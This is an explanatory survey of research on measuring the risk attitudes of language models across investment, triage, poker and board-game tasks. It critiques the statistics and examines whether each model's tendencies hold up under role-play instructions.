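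Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The bracketed terms are 136 and 1,044, so a model with a β below 6/908, or 0.0066, would choose the riskier portfolio. Qwen3 8B would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. In Buchanan and Foster's sample question, one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The threshold there is 0.0167, so all twelve models should lean toward the riskier portfolio even though they are all risk-averse.

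The choices passed most of the consistency tests. Every model preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, and preferences among three portfolios were rarely circular. The models did worse when an irrelevant part of the question changed. When the same portfolio appeared under both labels, most models strongly favored one label. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by swapping the labels and averaging the results. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two should not affect the choice between those two, but it typically changed the odds between them by a factor of about 15 in Gemma 4 31B and about 1.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference is partly because Gemma's preferences are much stronger to begin with, and odds can change fifteenfold without reversing a choice.

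The paper's title calls these preferences innate, which can only mean that they appear without an instruction. Buchanan and Foster retrained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one toward a β of 0.0001 and the other toward 0.0045. On new portfolios, the retrained models had βs of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close to their targets but miss by more than three standard errors, so the targets fall outside the 95% intervals, although the paper says they fall inside.

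Buchanan and Foster's results come from one-token answers about investments, and they leave open whether the preferences they found extend further. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reports diverse and stable risk preferences in 50 models, but also in economic tasks. Neither result shows whether a model that invests cautiously would also be cautious with a hospital's patients.

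### Recording perceived risk separately from the decision

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, by Bowen Sun and colleagues, addresses that question most directly. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks, with 100 trials per model in each:

- In drone navigation, the model steers across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns, with walls in the way and a hidden wind. Afterwards it rates the danger of the environment from 0 to 100. Its decision score compares moves up or down, which count as cautious, with moves forward.
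- In medical triage, the model follows a simulated patient's vital signs, rates the patient's risk from 0 to 100 and assigns a priority from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). A higher number counts as bolder, because it leaves the patient waiting longer.
- In portfolio choice, the model sees 60 steps of price history for three assets, rates the market's risk from 0 to 100 and divides its money among them. Putting more into the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

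The test records risk ratings as well as priorities because priorities alone cannot distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that accepts it. Suppose two models assess the same patient. One rates the risk at 70 and assigns priority 2, while the other rates it at 40 and assigns priority 3. If each would have assigned the other's priority given the other's rating, they differ in how they read vital signs, not in how much risk they accept. If both rate the risk at 70 and still assign different priorities, they differ in how much risk they accept.

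Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. They then used *ordered logistic regression*, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. With x for the rating divided by 100 and Y for the decision category, the model is

ln[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = c_k − s·x, for k = 1 to 4.

The four cut-offs c_k set the boundaries between categories, and the slope s determines how strongly the decision responds to perceived risk. A negative slope means that a model becomes more cautious as perceived risk rises, and Sun and colleagues found negative slopes throughout.

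The fitted probabilities give an expected decision for every level of perceived risk, x. The measure of risk attitude is the area under the curve of expected decision against x, from x = 0 to x = 1, which equals the average expected decision over that range. If the curve were a straight line from 4 at no perceived risk to 2 at the maximum, the area would be 3. A model that is half a category bolder at every level of perceived risk would have a line from 4.5 to 2.5 and an area of 3.5.

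This improves on counting bold choices, but the separation is incomplete. The ratings are self-reports, so they can reflect a habit of giving high or low numbers. If two models treat every patient the same way but one habitually rates patients at 80 where the other rates them at 60, the first model's decisions are paired with higher perceived risk. Its curve moves to the right, its area grows and it looks bolder. This habit would probably appear in all three tasks, so it could produce a stable order of models even if their attitudes to risk were the same. Reversing the rating scale in half of the trials would test for this.

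In the drone task, the model rates the danger after reading a summary of its own flight, including its collisions, so a model that flies recklessly may rate the environment as more dangerous because it hit more walls. Moving up or down also cannot undo the wind's effect, which is to push the drone along its row, but it does help the drone get around walls, so the caution score may partly measure route-finding.

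In the portfolio task, Sun and colleagues list the same expected return for all three assets. A model that worked this out would have little reason to hold the most volatile one, even if it were not risk-averse.

The prompts also assign roles, such as "a precise drone pilot" in one task and "an investment analyst" in another. All six models received the same roles, and a ranking of the models that stays the same when the role changes is some evidence of robustness, but none of these results shows how a model behaves without an assigned role.

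### Does the order of models hold?

Sun and colleagues report that five of the six models ranked in the same order on all three tasks, with a *Kendall's W* of 1.00 and a p-value of 0.017. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when every model's ranks add up to the same total. The calculation leaves out the sixth model, Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

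Sun and colleagues do not report W across all six models, but readers can calculate it from the ranks they list. In the table, rank 1 is the most cautious model and rank 6 is the boldest.

| Model | Drone | Triage | Portfolio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
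| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

For m tasks and n models, the formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. The average here is 10.5, so

S = 30.25 + 6.25 + 0.25 + 12.25 + 42.25 + 6.25 = 97.5
W = (12 × 97.5) / (9 × 210) = 0.62.

Multiplying W by m(n − 1) gives 9.29. Under a chi-square distribution with n − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.10. The same method reproduces the published p-value of 0.017 for five models.

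A W of 0.62 is also weaker than it sounds, because three random rankings have an average W of 0.33, not zero. Leaving out Grok 4 raises W to 1.00, while leaving out any other single model lowers it to 0.56.

There is some justification for excluding Grok 4, which was the least consistent of the six models in its decisions. Among trials with similar danger ratings, it chose its most common category 80% of the time on average, compared with 88% to nearly 100% for the others. But Sun and colleagues did not exclude it under a rule about consistency. Such a rule could equally have excluded Qwen3 Max, whose danger ratings in the drone task varied about twice as much as Grok 4's under identical conditions.

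The agreement among the other five models is also unlikely to be luck. The chi-square method is crude for so few rankings and overstates both p-values. If the orders were random, the probability that the second and third tasks would both repeat the first task's order for five given models would be (1/120)², or 1 in 14,400. Any of the six models could have been the exception, which raises the probability to at most 1 in 2,400.

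A fair reading is that five of the six models kept their order and one moved from one end to the other. The order reflects something about those five models, so a tester with a seventh cannot assume that it will behave like them. With one exception in six, exceptions could be rare or could make up more than half of all models. The order was also stable across tasks only for the area measure, not for the slopes, which show how sharply a model responds to perceived risk.

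Much the same group is presenting another study, *Benchmarking Risk Attitudes of Large Language Models*, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2026. The University of Florida's October article, *AI with attitude?*, says that models that made risk-seeking choices in one task tended to do so in the others, but it gives no ranks or correlations and mentions no exceptions. Eric Jing Du, who leads the group, says that models vary a lot, as people do. The July paper instead found that the six models fell within a narrow part of the human range. The newer study compares models before and after training on human feedback, which may account for the wider spread.

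Du also takes the models' consistency over hundreds of repetitions as a sign of an internal mechanism, but repeated runs of one prompt would agree closely anyway. A more useful finding is that experts who read the models' decision logs with the names hidden often misjudged how much risk the models took, so reading a few transcripts can't replace measuring it.

### Poker against copies and against rivals

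In a game, opponents change which choices are sensible. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em at tables of six. Before any shared cards appear, each player receives two private cards and decides whether to put in chips to stay in the hand. *Participation* is the share of hands in which a model chooses to put chips in at that stage, and *proactiveness* is the share in which it raises the bet.

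The models first played against copies of themselves at six-seat tables, for 30 sessions of 100 hands each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro were the most cautious, entering about 18% to 23% of hands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro entered more, and GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. GPT-5.4 also raised in about 21% of hands, compared with 6% to 15% for the three most cautious models. The gaps between models were larger than the variation from session to session.

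Qwen's place in the cautious group is less certain than the others'. It won 17.0% of all hands and 52.5% of those it entered, which implies it entered about 32% of hands. The two counts may define entering differently, but the paper does not reconcile them.

Rong and colleagues then seated the six models together for another 30 sessions. Four of them showed no significant change in either measure. GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious, so the two extremes moved further apart. The stability of the other four is partly due to the design, because a model saw only the current hand at each decision and could not learn from earlier hands that a particular rival was reckless. The mixed tables did change the situations each model faced, through different bets, folds and chip stacks.

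The prompt assigns no character or profession, and in that respect it is a better default condition than the drone and portfolio prompts. Its opening, "You are selecting a legal action for a benchmark simulation", describes the task, and it adds that no real money is involved, to prevent refusals. However, it identifies the task as a test and includes instructions on how to play well. The model is told to consider its position at the table, its remaining chips and the *pot odds*, the amount needed to stay in compared with the size of the pot.

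Rong and colleagues also tested higher stakes by raising the *big blind*, a forced bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Every player still began with 1,000 chips. Claude's participation fell by an average of 4.75 percentage points with each increase, MiMo's by 4.67 and DeepSeek's by 3.91. GPT-5.4's rate of raising fell faster than its participation, and Gemini's play hardly changed.

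On these figures, which of Gemini and DeepSeek is more cautious depends on the stakes. Gemini was the most cautious model at low stakes and stayed at 18% or above as they rose. DeepSeek began at no more than about 23% and lost nearly 12 points over the three steps, which would leave it near 11%, though a straight-line trend is only an approximation. In another test, one model at the table began with only 500 or 100 chips. Most models then played fewer hands, but Gemini again barely responded.

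The poker study and the three-task study both include models from the same five companies. GPT models were the boldest of the five in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious in the three tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered more poker hands than the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Qwen3 Max was the second boldest in the three tasks, but Rong and colleagues place Qwen3.6-Plus in the cautious group at poker. Because the model versions differ, these changes may come from new training as well as from the change of task. Either way, how cautious a company's model is in one setting does not reliably predict how cautious its next model will be in another.

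### When style may be skill

A player that misjudges its odds can make the same moves as one that likes risk. Suppose a pot holds 90 chips and a player must add 30 to stay in. Ignoring later bets, staying in gains chips on average if the chance of winning is above 30/120, or 25%. One model estimates its chance at 20% and folds, while another estimates 30% for the same cards and stays in. Both are risk-neutral and differ only in their estimates, but over many hands the second will look like a risk-taker.

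Win rates are not enough to determine which explanation is right. At the same-model tables, every model won about 17% of hands. Six identical players would each win about a sixth whatever their style, so this does not show that cautious and bold styles are equally good. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 8%. GPT-5.4 also won 58% of the hands it entered, the highest share at the table, although it entered more hands than any other model. That looks more like good judgement than recklessness, since cautious rivals often fold and let others take the pot.

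The published table gives the average number of chips gained in winning hands but omits the chips lost in the rest, so GPT-5.4 could have won many hands and still lost chips overall. Rong and colleagues state that they did not use the results to rank the models' skill.

The same doubt applies to the three-task study. Sun and colleagues infer that risk attitude is independent of capability from the stable order of the models. The inference doesn't work, because differences in capability would also be stable. A model that reads price charts, vital signs and maps better than another may keep its place in all three tasks for that reason. Showing independence would require comparing the areas with a measure of capability, across many more than six models.

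Skill can also hide differences in style between models. Ge et al. and Mikaelson et al. both found that some recent models chose almost identically between gambles, but those models might still differ on decisions that calculation can't settle.

### How deeply a model reasons about others

Playing a game well depends partly on predicting what other players will do. *Level-k theory* classifies players by how many steps of this reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a *beauty contest*, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level 0 averages 50, level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level 3 picks 14.8. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, but people average about 37.

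Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Using one model family reduces the training differences that complicate comparisons between companies. Teo concludes that larger models reason more deeply, but the beauty contest results support this only if two of the six sizes are left out. Among the other four, larger models guessed lower numbers. The reported p-value of 0.042 is just the 1-in-24 chance that four models would fall into a given order at random.

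One of the two exceptions, a model with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9 when its parameters were rounded to four bits and about 44.5 when they were rounded to eight. The other, the largest model, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning if the tester assumes the model started from 50, but two steps if the tester assumes it started from 100. The second reading works because 44.44 is 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, the highest guess left after two rounds of ruling out numbers that cannot win.

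In the second game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and may put some into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing leaves the giver worse off but benefits the group. Teo asked models how much they would give, depending on the average contribution of the other players. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, which roughly matches people who cooperate if others do.

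Judging by these replies, the largest model was the most responsive to other players, but its guess in the beauty contest was among the shallowest on Teo's own scale. So even within one model family, the rankings by strategic depth did not fully match between the two games.

Teo also found that the models kept to a fixed approach within a game. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it usually kept giving as before when the prompt announced the final round. Teo explains this by proposing that a model retrieves a way of playing it associates with the type of game, rather than working one out from the current position. If so, steady play across rounds is weak evidence of a general tendency, since the model could play differently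 in another type of game.

### One label for different tendencies

Rank-order stability also requires that the scores compared are measures of the same thing. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten models with downloadable weights in five games, with 300 runs for each pairing. From the models' moves they calculated seven scores, three of which they call "risk appetite":

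- In Chicken, a player dares or swerves, and the worst result comes when both dare. Risk appetite is the share of rounds in which a model dares.
- In Stag Hunt, hunting the stag pays more than hunting a hare, but only if the other player hunts the stag too. Risk appetite is the share of rounds in which a model goes for the stag.
- In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Risk appetite is the average size of a model's bid.

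Mammadli and colleagues then looked for the combinations of scores that best separate the models. Two dimensions accounted for 69% of the differences, and they interpret these as competitiveness (43%) and trust (26%). Daring in Chicken and bidding high were associated with more competitiveness, and hunting the stag with less. Together, the two dimensions imply a correlation of about −0.5 between daring in Chicken and hunting the stag, so averaging the three scores would combine tendencies that partly cancel.

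Beliefs about the other player help explain the disagreement. Hunting the stag is risky for a model that expects its partner to let it down, but nearly safe for one that trusts its partner. The stag hunt score therefore reflects both what the model expects of the other player and how willing it is to take risks. A separate rating of perceived risk is meant to keep the two from being confused. In the auction, a player's best bid is whatever the item is worth to it, so bidding more is usually a mistake and is weak evidence of an appetite for risk.

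The 69% figure does not show that two traits underlie the models' play. With only ten models and seven scores, two dimensions would typically account for more than half of the variation even if the scores were random. Some scores also overlap by construction, because two models can both hunt the stag only if each chooses to.

Models from the same family could play the same game very differently. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of Chicken rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared. The 8-billion version scored 70 out of 100, and the other two scored about 87. Neither size nor a simple account in which more skill brings more caution can explain why only the middle version dared. This is one of the better signs that a difference in play can reflect something other than competence, though it comes from one game with one set of payoffs.

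### Planning a comparison across tasks

A tester who wants to claim that one model is generally more cautious than another can deal with most of these problems in advance.

1. Decide before the runs which choice counts as bold in each task, and explain why. If the answer depends on what the model expects another player to do, ask for that expectation separately.
2. Run a version that states the odds. In poker, the prompt could give the model's chance of winning the hand. If the differences between models shrink, part of what looked like boldness was a difference in judgement.
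3. Include some choices with a clearly better option, and report them as a measure of competence. Leave them out of the score for risk.
4. Use scripted opponents as well as other models. A script plays the same way against everyone, so it separates a model's own style from its reactions to particular rivals.
5. Set any rule for excluding a model before seeing the ranks, and publish W with and without the excluded models.
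6. Use more models. With three tasks, a W of 0.62 gives a p-value of about 0.10 for six models but about 0.04 for twelve.
7. Resample the trials within each task and rank the models again each time. Ranks hide the size of the gaps, and two models with nearly equal scores may change places by chance.

The number of runs needed also depends on the task. Mammadli and colleagues used the results of 300 runs as the standard for ordering pairs of models. In a game about setting production levels, they needed 20 runs to get the order right 95% of the time. They needed 200 in Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among battlefields, because nearly all the models spread their budgets evenly.

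## Adding role-play instructions to see what survives

A model whose rank among other models is consistent across tasks may still change rank when it is given a role to play. Role-play instructions can push a model's questionnaire score to either end of the scale. Their effect on its choices is less predictable, and a tester can measure it by running the same task with and without the instructions.

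### One task under three instructions

The test uses three versions of the same prompt. One assigns no role, one assigns a role that matches the model's default tendency, and one assigns a role that opposes it. For a model that usually takes a sure amount over a gamble, the matching role is "You are a cautious person" and the opposing role is "You are a daring person." The options, labels, order and number of runs stay the same in all three versions.

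The fitting role is a control. If a model starts refusing or answering erratically under both roles, the cause is probably role-play in general rather than the content of either role. The tester should also run the default condition twice to see how much the choices differ when nothing has changed.

Suppose three models make risky choices at the following rates.

| Model | No role | Cautious role | Bold role | Average |
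|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 80% | 36.7% |
| B | 35% | 12% | 85% | 44.0% |
| C | 50% | 14% | 88% | 50.7% |
| Average | 35.0% | 12.0% | 84.3% | 43.8% |

To find how much of the variation follows the instruction, the tester takes the distance of each column average from the overall average, squares it, adds the three squares and multiplies by the number of models. The row averages give the model's part in the same way:

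instruction: 3 × (8.78² + 31.78² + 40.56²) ≈ 8,200
model: 3 × (7.11² + 0.22² + 6.89²) ≈ 290

The nine figures have a total variation of about 8,690, so differences between instructions account for 94% of it and differences between models account for 3%. The remaining 2% is *interaction*, which arises when the same instruction affects models differently.

Yet the order of the models never changes. The tendency survives role-play in the sense that models keep their order when they all receive the same instruction, but not in the sense that each model goes on choosing much as it did without one. A company choosing a model for a product that always runs with a role needs the order to stay the same, while someone who wants assurance that users can't talk a cautious model into recklessness needs that model's choices to stay much the same.

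The percentages depend on which roles the tester picked, as does the split in *EigenBench*. Removing the bold role raises the model's share from 3% to 23% and lowers the instruction's to 63%, even though the models are the same. A report should therefore give the rates along with any split.

The models can stay in the same order even as their rates converge. The gap between A and C is 30 points without a role, 4 points under the cautious role and 8 under the bold one. Some narrowing is unavoidable near 0% and 100%, and comparing odds accounts for that. The bold role multiplied A's odds of a risky choice by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. The same multiplication would have taken B to 90% and C to 94%, not far above their actual rates. If the cautious role had changed every model's odds as it changed A's, B would be at 19% and C at 31%. They are at 12% and 14%, so the cautious role removed most of the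 difference between the models. Telling 10% from 14% with reasonable confidence would take more than 500 runs per model, so with 50 runs the order under the cautious role could easily be luck.

The earlier paper *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays* (2024) introduced "role-play at scale", in which a model answers the same questions about values many times under randomly chosen personas that push in no particular direction. The answers still leaned one way overall, which the paper attributes to the model. But answers can shift a lot under individual personas even when the average is steady, so a role that directly opposes the tendency is a harder test.

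### Tendencies that researchers trained in

Liu and colleagues applied opposing instructions on a large scale in their benchmark, SPACE. They trained two variants of each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One variant leaned toward "Thinking" (logic and consistency) and the other toward "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), labels taken from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. The training method, *direct preference optimization*, shows a model pairs of answers and makes one answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The researchers then gave each variant a short instruction to decide in the opposite style.

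One task offers a choice between two slot-machine-like options, after the model has seen one payoff from the first machine and three from the second. Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine at these rates:

- 74.3% as released
- 31.3% after Feeling training
- 66.3% after Feeling training, with the Thinking instruction
- 78.6% as released, with the Thinking instruction

Training lowered the rate by 43 points. When both versions of the model had the Thinking instruction, the trained one's rate was still 12.3 points lower, so less than a third of the effect survived.

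Liu and colleagues report that 102 of 138 trained shifts (74%) across all tasks kept their direction under an opposing instruction. This count is hard to interpret because it compares the trained model under instruction with the released model without one, which mixes the effect of training with that of the instruction. It also includes shifts of zero. In 15 of the 102 cases, the model chose a given option either 0% of the time in all four conditions or 100% of the time in all four, so there was no trained shift to preserve.

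For risky choices, by contrast, the count understates how many shifts survived. Liu and colleagues count only three of eight shifts as keeping their direction when the models chose between gambles with different spreads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feeling training raised the share of wider-spread choices from 48.5% to 69.8%, and the Thinking instruction lowered it to 46.0%. They class this as a reversal because 46.0% is below 48.5%. But the released model chose the wider spread only 29.7% of the time under the same instruction, so about 16 of the original 21 points remained. On this fairer comparison, at least five of the eight shifts kept their direction, though some became tiny, such as one in Llama 3.2 3B that shrank from 15 points to 1.5.

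SPACE is good evidence that training can leave a tendency that a short instruction does not erase. But the models it tested were small, and a released assistant's default comes from much longer and more varied post-training, so that default could be easier or harder to override.

The instruction had a stronger effect on the questionnaire than on the machines. The Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B gave the Feeling answer 82.6% of the time without an instruction and 10.9% with the Thinking instruction. With the same Thinking instruction, the released model gave it 8.7% of the time, so almost none of the trained difference remained.

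### Self-reports follow a role more closely than decisions do

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested that contrast in 14 models. They wrote eleven short decision tasks, each aimed at one aspect of a Big Five trait. The model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, then explains it in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the number and explanation together from 1 to 5, and a statistical adjustment aligns the scores with people's. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks on which people's decisions correlated with their own questionnaire answers.

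Even when the models had no role to play, their decisions did not match their self-descriptions. Thirteen of the 14 models described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions suggested. GLM-5, for example, scored 1.08 for neuroticism on the questionnaire and 3.39 on the tasks.

The researchers then assigned roles that called for a score of 4 or 2 on a given trait, and measured how far each model landed from the target. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports. The average miss was 0.12 points for self-reports and 0.55 for decisions in DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 0.19 and 0.56 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, five of the 12 differences were smaller than 0.06 points, including DeepSeek V3's (0.655 and 0.659), so about half of the models show the effect clearly.

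The targets are also harder to justify for decisions. Among people, the correlations between the tasks and the questionnaire ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. With correlations that modest, a person who scores 4 on the questionnaire will typically score closer to the average on the matching task. A model that portrayed such a person perfectly would miss the target of 4 in its decisions.

Missing the target score also doesn't show that the default survived. Suppose a model's decisions score 3.0 without a role, and the role's target is 4. If they score 3.4 with the role, the default may still be affecting them, but if they score 4.6, the model has exaggerated the role. Both scores miss by 0.6, and Yang and colleagues average the size of the misses without their direction, so their averages can't distinguish the two cases.

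Another of their experiments suggests that models sometimes fail to apply a role to the decision they face, which may explain part of what looks like a stubborn default. Before deciding, each model had to state its personality, say which of its traits the situation involved, and plan how to act consistently. This reduced the average gap between self-reports and decisions by 21%, and the gap shrank in 12 of the 13 models with results. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona narrowed the gap about four-fifths as much as the full procedure, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly widened it.

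### Moves in chess and Ludo

Games let a tester present the same position under every role. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* tested 199 chess positions with four prompts: neutral, aggressive, defensive, and one describing a beginner who counts material. The aggressive prompt produced the same move as the neutral one in 26.0% of positions, the defensive prompt in 17.0%, and the beginner prompt in 29.5%.

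These figures lack a baseline, so they don't prove that roles override the default. The experiment used 800 calls for four prompts, about one call per prompt and position, so it had no second neutral run to compare with the first. A 26% match would be a huge effect if two neutral runs would agree 95% of the time, but a modest one if they would agree only 35% of the time because many positions have several decent moves.

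Two different moves can be equally cautious, so a change of move doesn't necessarily show a change in tendency, either. The study's measures of playing style are more informative. The aggressive role produced the highest attack scores, as expected, but less accurate play than the neutral prompt. The defensive role produced the best moves overall. Telling a model to be defensive may therefore change both how much risk it takes and how well it plays.

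In Ludo, each player races four pieces around a board by rolling a die, and landing on an opponent's piece sends it back to the start. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, gave six models 480 prepared positions, both with no role and with each of four roles. The roles were aggressive (put captures first), greedy (put finishing first), safe (favour protected squares) and unforgiving (retaliate). The table shows how often each model captured a piece when it could have moved to safety instead.

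| Model | No role | Aggressive | Greedy | Safe | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 71% | 80% | 63% | 39% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 53% | 40% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 14% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 19% | 21% | 9% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 23% | 15% | 25% |

The calculation from the invented example gives nearly the opposite result here, with 84% of the variation following the model, 3% following the role and 13% coming from the interaction between them. The models kept only part of their order across conditions. Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B captured most often in every condition, but DeepSeek rose from last place without a role to third under the unforgiving role.

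Some models moved in the opposite direction from their role instructions, so the 84% does not show that default tendencies prevailed over instructions. The aggressive role told models to capture whenever possible, but three of the six captured less often. The safe role raised Haiku's capture rate from 66% to 88%. These models did not stick to their defaults. When the tester averages over models, opposite reactions partly cancel, which lowers the role's share.

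Difficulty with the game probably explains some of this. The prompt gives the positions as numbers and does not list the legal moves, so a model has to work out which piece can capture before it can follow an instruction to capture. Without a role, Qwen2.5-7B chose an illegal move in 55% of these positions, so only 18 of the 40 counted. The prompt also ends by asking for the best legal move to win, which conflicts with any role that puts style ahead of winning.

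Another choice in the same game is a better example of a tendency that survives role-play instructions. When DeepSeek-Chat could either capture a piece or finish one of its own by bringing it home, it captured every time, with no role and under all four roles. It did so even under the greedy role, which explicitly ranks finishing above capturing. The model made no illegal moves in these positions without a role. Either it has a firm preference for captures or it fails to recognise finishing moves. Qwen-Plus responded far more to the roles, capturing 20% of the time without one and 93% under the aggressive one.

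### Personas compared with a change of story

A tester can also compare the effect of assigning a role with the effect of redescribing the task. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper in a Federal Reserve series, does this with a game in which the model offers another player a share of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the models tested offered close to half, while Gemma 3 offered zero every time.

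The researchers then assigned the models 60 personas from a set of fictional Americans, such as Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm. Each persona included details such as age, city and occupation. They collected about 25,000 replies from each of seven models. The persona and its position in the prompt together accounted for 65% of the variation in offers for Gemma 3, but less than 6% for each of the other six models.

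Changing the story had a larger and more consistent effect. In one version, a currency trader may offer a buyer a discount, but the trader still gets the full value if the buyer refuses, so the best selfish choice is again to offer nothing. Both Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, offered zero, although Scout had offered nearly half in the original game. Offers from other models generally fell as the stories became more technical and anonymous.

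The offer even depended on whether the model was advising a player or acting as one. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised the player who divides the money, but offered about 44% when told to act as that player. A tester who wants a role-free task therefore has to decide whether the model is choosing or advising, and keep that the same throughout.

Cook and colleagues conclude that personas steer models less than framing does. That is accurate for these personas, but Kayla's profile doesn't mention how she shares money, so a model could play her faithfully and still offer half. A persona such as "You are selfish and keep whatever you can" would have tested whether the tendency to split evenly survives an instruction that conflicts with it.

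The currency story keeps the payoffs but removes a reason for generosity, since a fair-minded person may share a windfall with a stranger and still see no reason to give a bank a discount. The fall to zero may therefore mean that the preference responds sensibly to the situation, rather than that framing destroys it. Some models also seem to have misread the original game. Gemma 3 explained a low offer by saying it expected the other player to accept "something rather than nothing", but in this game the model loses nothing if the other player refuses.

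In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that assigning roles had little effect in three standard psychological tasks. In the first, players learn from experience which of four decks of cards pay best. In the second, they see how many of ten boxes are red and how many are blue, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bet part of their score. In the third, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The main experiment compared five models with 360 people, but the role-play check used only GPT-4o, with ten runs for each variant. The roles included characters defined by age, sex and ethnicity, as well as risk-taking and risk-averse characters.

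GPT-4o behaved in broadly the same way under every role. It preferred the good deck with rarer penalties, guessed the more common colour and hardly changed its bets as the odds improved. Only recasting the task as an economic or medical decision disrupted its choice of colour. As in the money game, changing the scenario affected its behaviour more than changing the role.

The average bet under each role is a better guide than these patterns to whether an attitude to risk survives. Guessing the more common colour is the correct choice, even for a daring character. The flat bets show how GPT-4o responds to the odds, but not how much it stakes. If the risk-taking role had raised every bet from 40% to 80% of the score, the pattern would still be flat, even though the model would be taking far more risk.

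### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the instructions asked for. The personas in the money game gave a biography and left the model to guess how such a person would share. The Thinking and Feeling instructions told the model how to decide but not what to choose. In Ludo, the aggressive role nearly specified the move. If choices stay the same under a vague role, that is weak evidence of a firm default, because the role may not have called for different choices. The evidence is most informative when the model understands a strong instruction to choose differently and still doesn't follow it.

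Choosing actions that fit a character is a separate skill from describing the character, which would explain why self-reports follow roles more closely than decisions do. A model playing an outgoing character can easily report on a questionnaire that it is outgoing, but in a board game it has to work out which piece such a character would move. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) supports this explanation. In a board game of world conquest, some personas improved a model's play, but only after the experimenters had translated them into explicit values for its rules of thumb.

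Tasks also differ in how much freedom they leave the model. A choice between 9 sure tokens and an even chance of winning 20 has no correct answer, so a role can easily change the model's choice. If seven of ten boxes are the same colour, that colour is the correct guess, and most roles give the model no reason to choose another. Prompts that tell the model to win or to maximize its score add a goal that competes with the role. When a task has a correct answer or a stated goal, a tester may mistake competence or obedience for a default tendency.

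How much appears to survive also depends on the measure. The chess study counted identical moves, Yang and colleagues measured distance from a target, and Liu and colleagues counted directions. None of them measured whether models keep their order or stay near their default rates. These two measures can also disagree. The three invented models kept their order, which would count as complete survival, but the average change under the bold role was 49 points, which would suggest that hardly anything survived.

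A tester can address several of these problems by varying the strength of the instruction. For the gamble over 20 tokens, the roles might range from "a bit bold" through "very bold" to "extremely bold", with the qualifiers that Serapio-García and colleagues attached to personality traits. Suppose two models both have a certainty equivalent of 7.5 tokens without a role. If one reaches 10 when told to be a bit bold and the other only when told to be extremely bold, the second model's default is more resistant to role-play instructions.

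The series should finish with a direct order to take the gamble every time. A model that disobeys may be refusing, misreading the options or very averse to risk, and the tester should read its replies before deciding which. If the model obeys, it can identify the gamble and choose it, so misreading is a much less likely reason for any caution it showed under the weaker roles.

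## Checking the measurement against conduct outside the test

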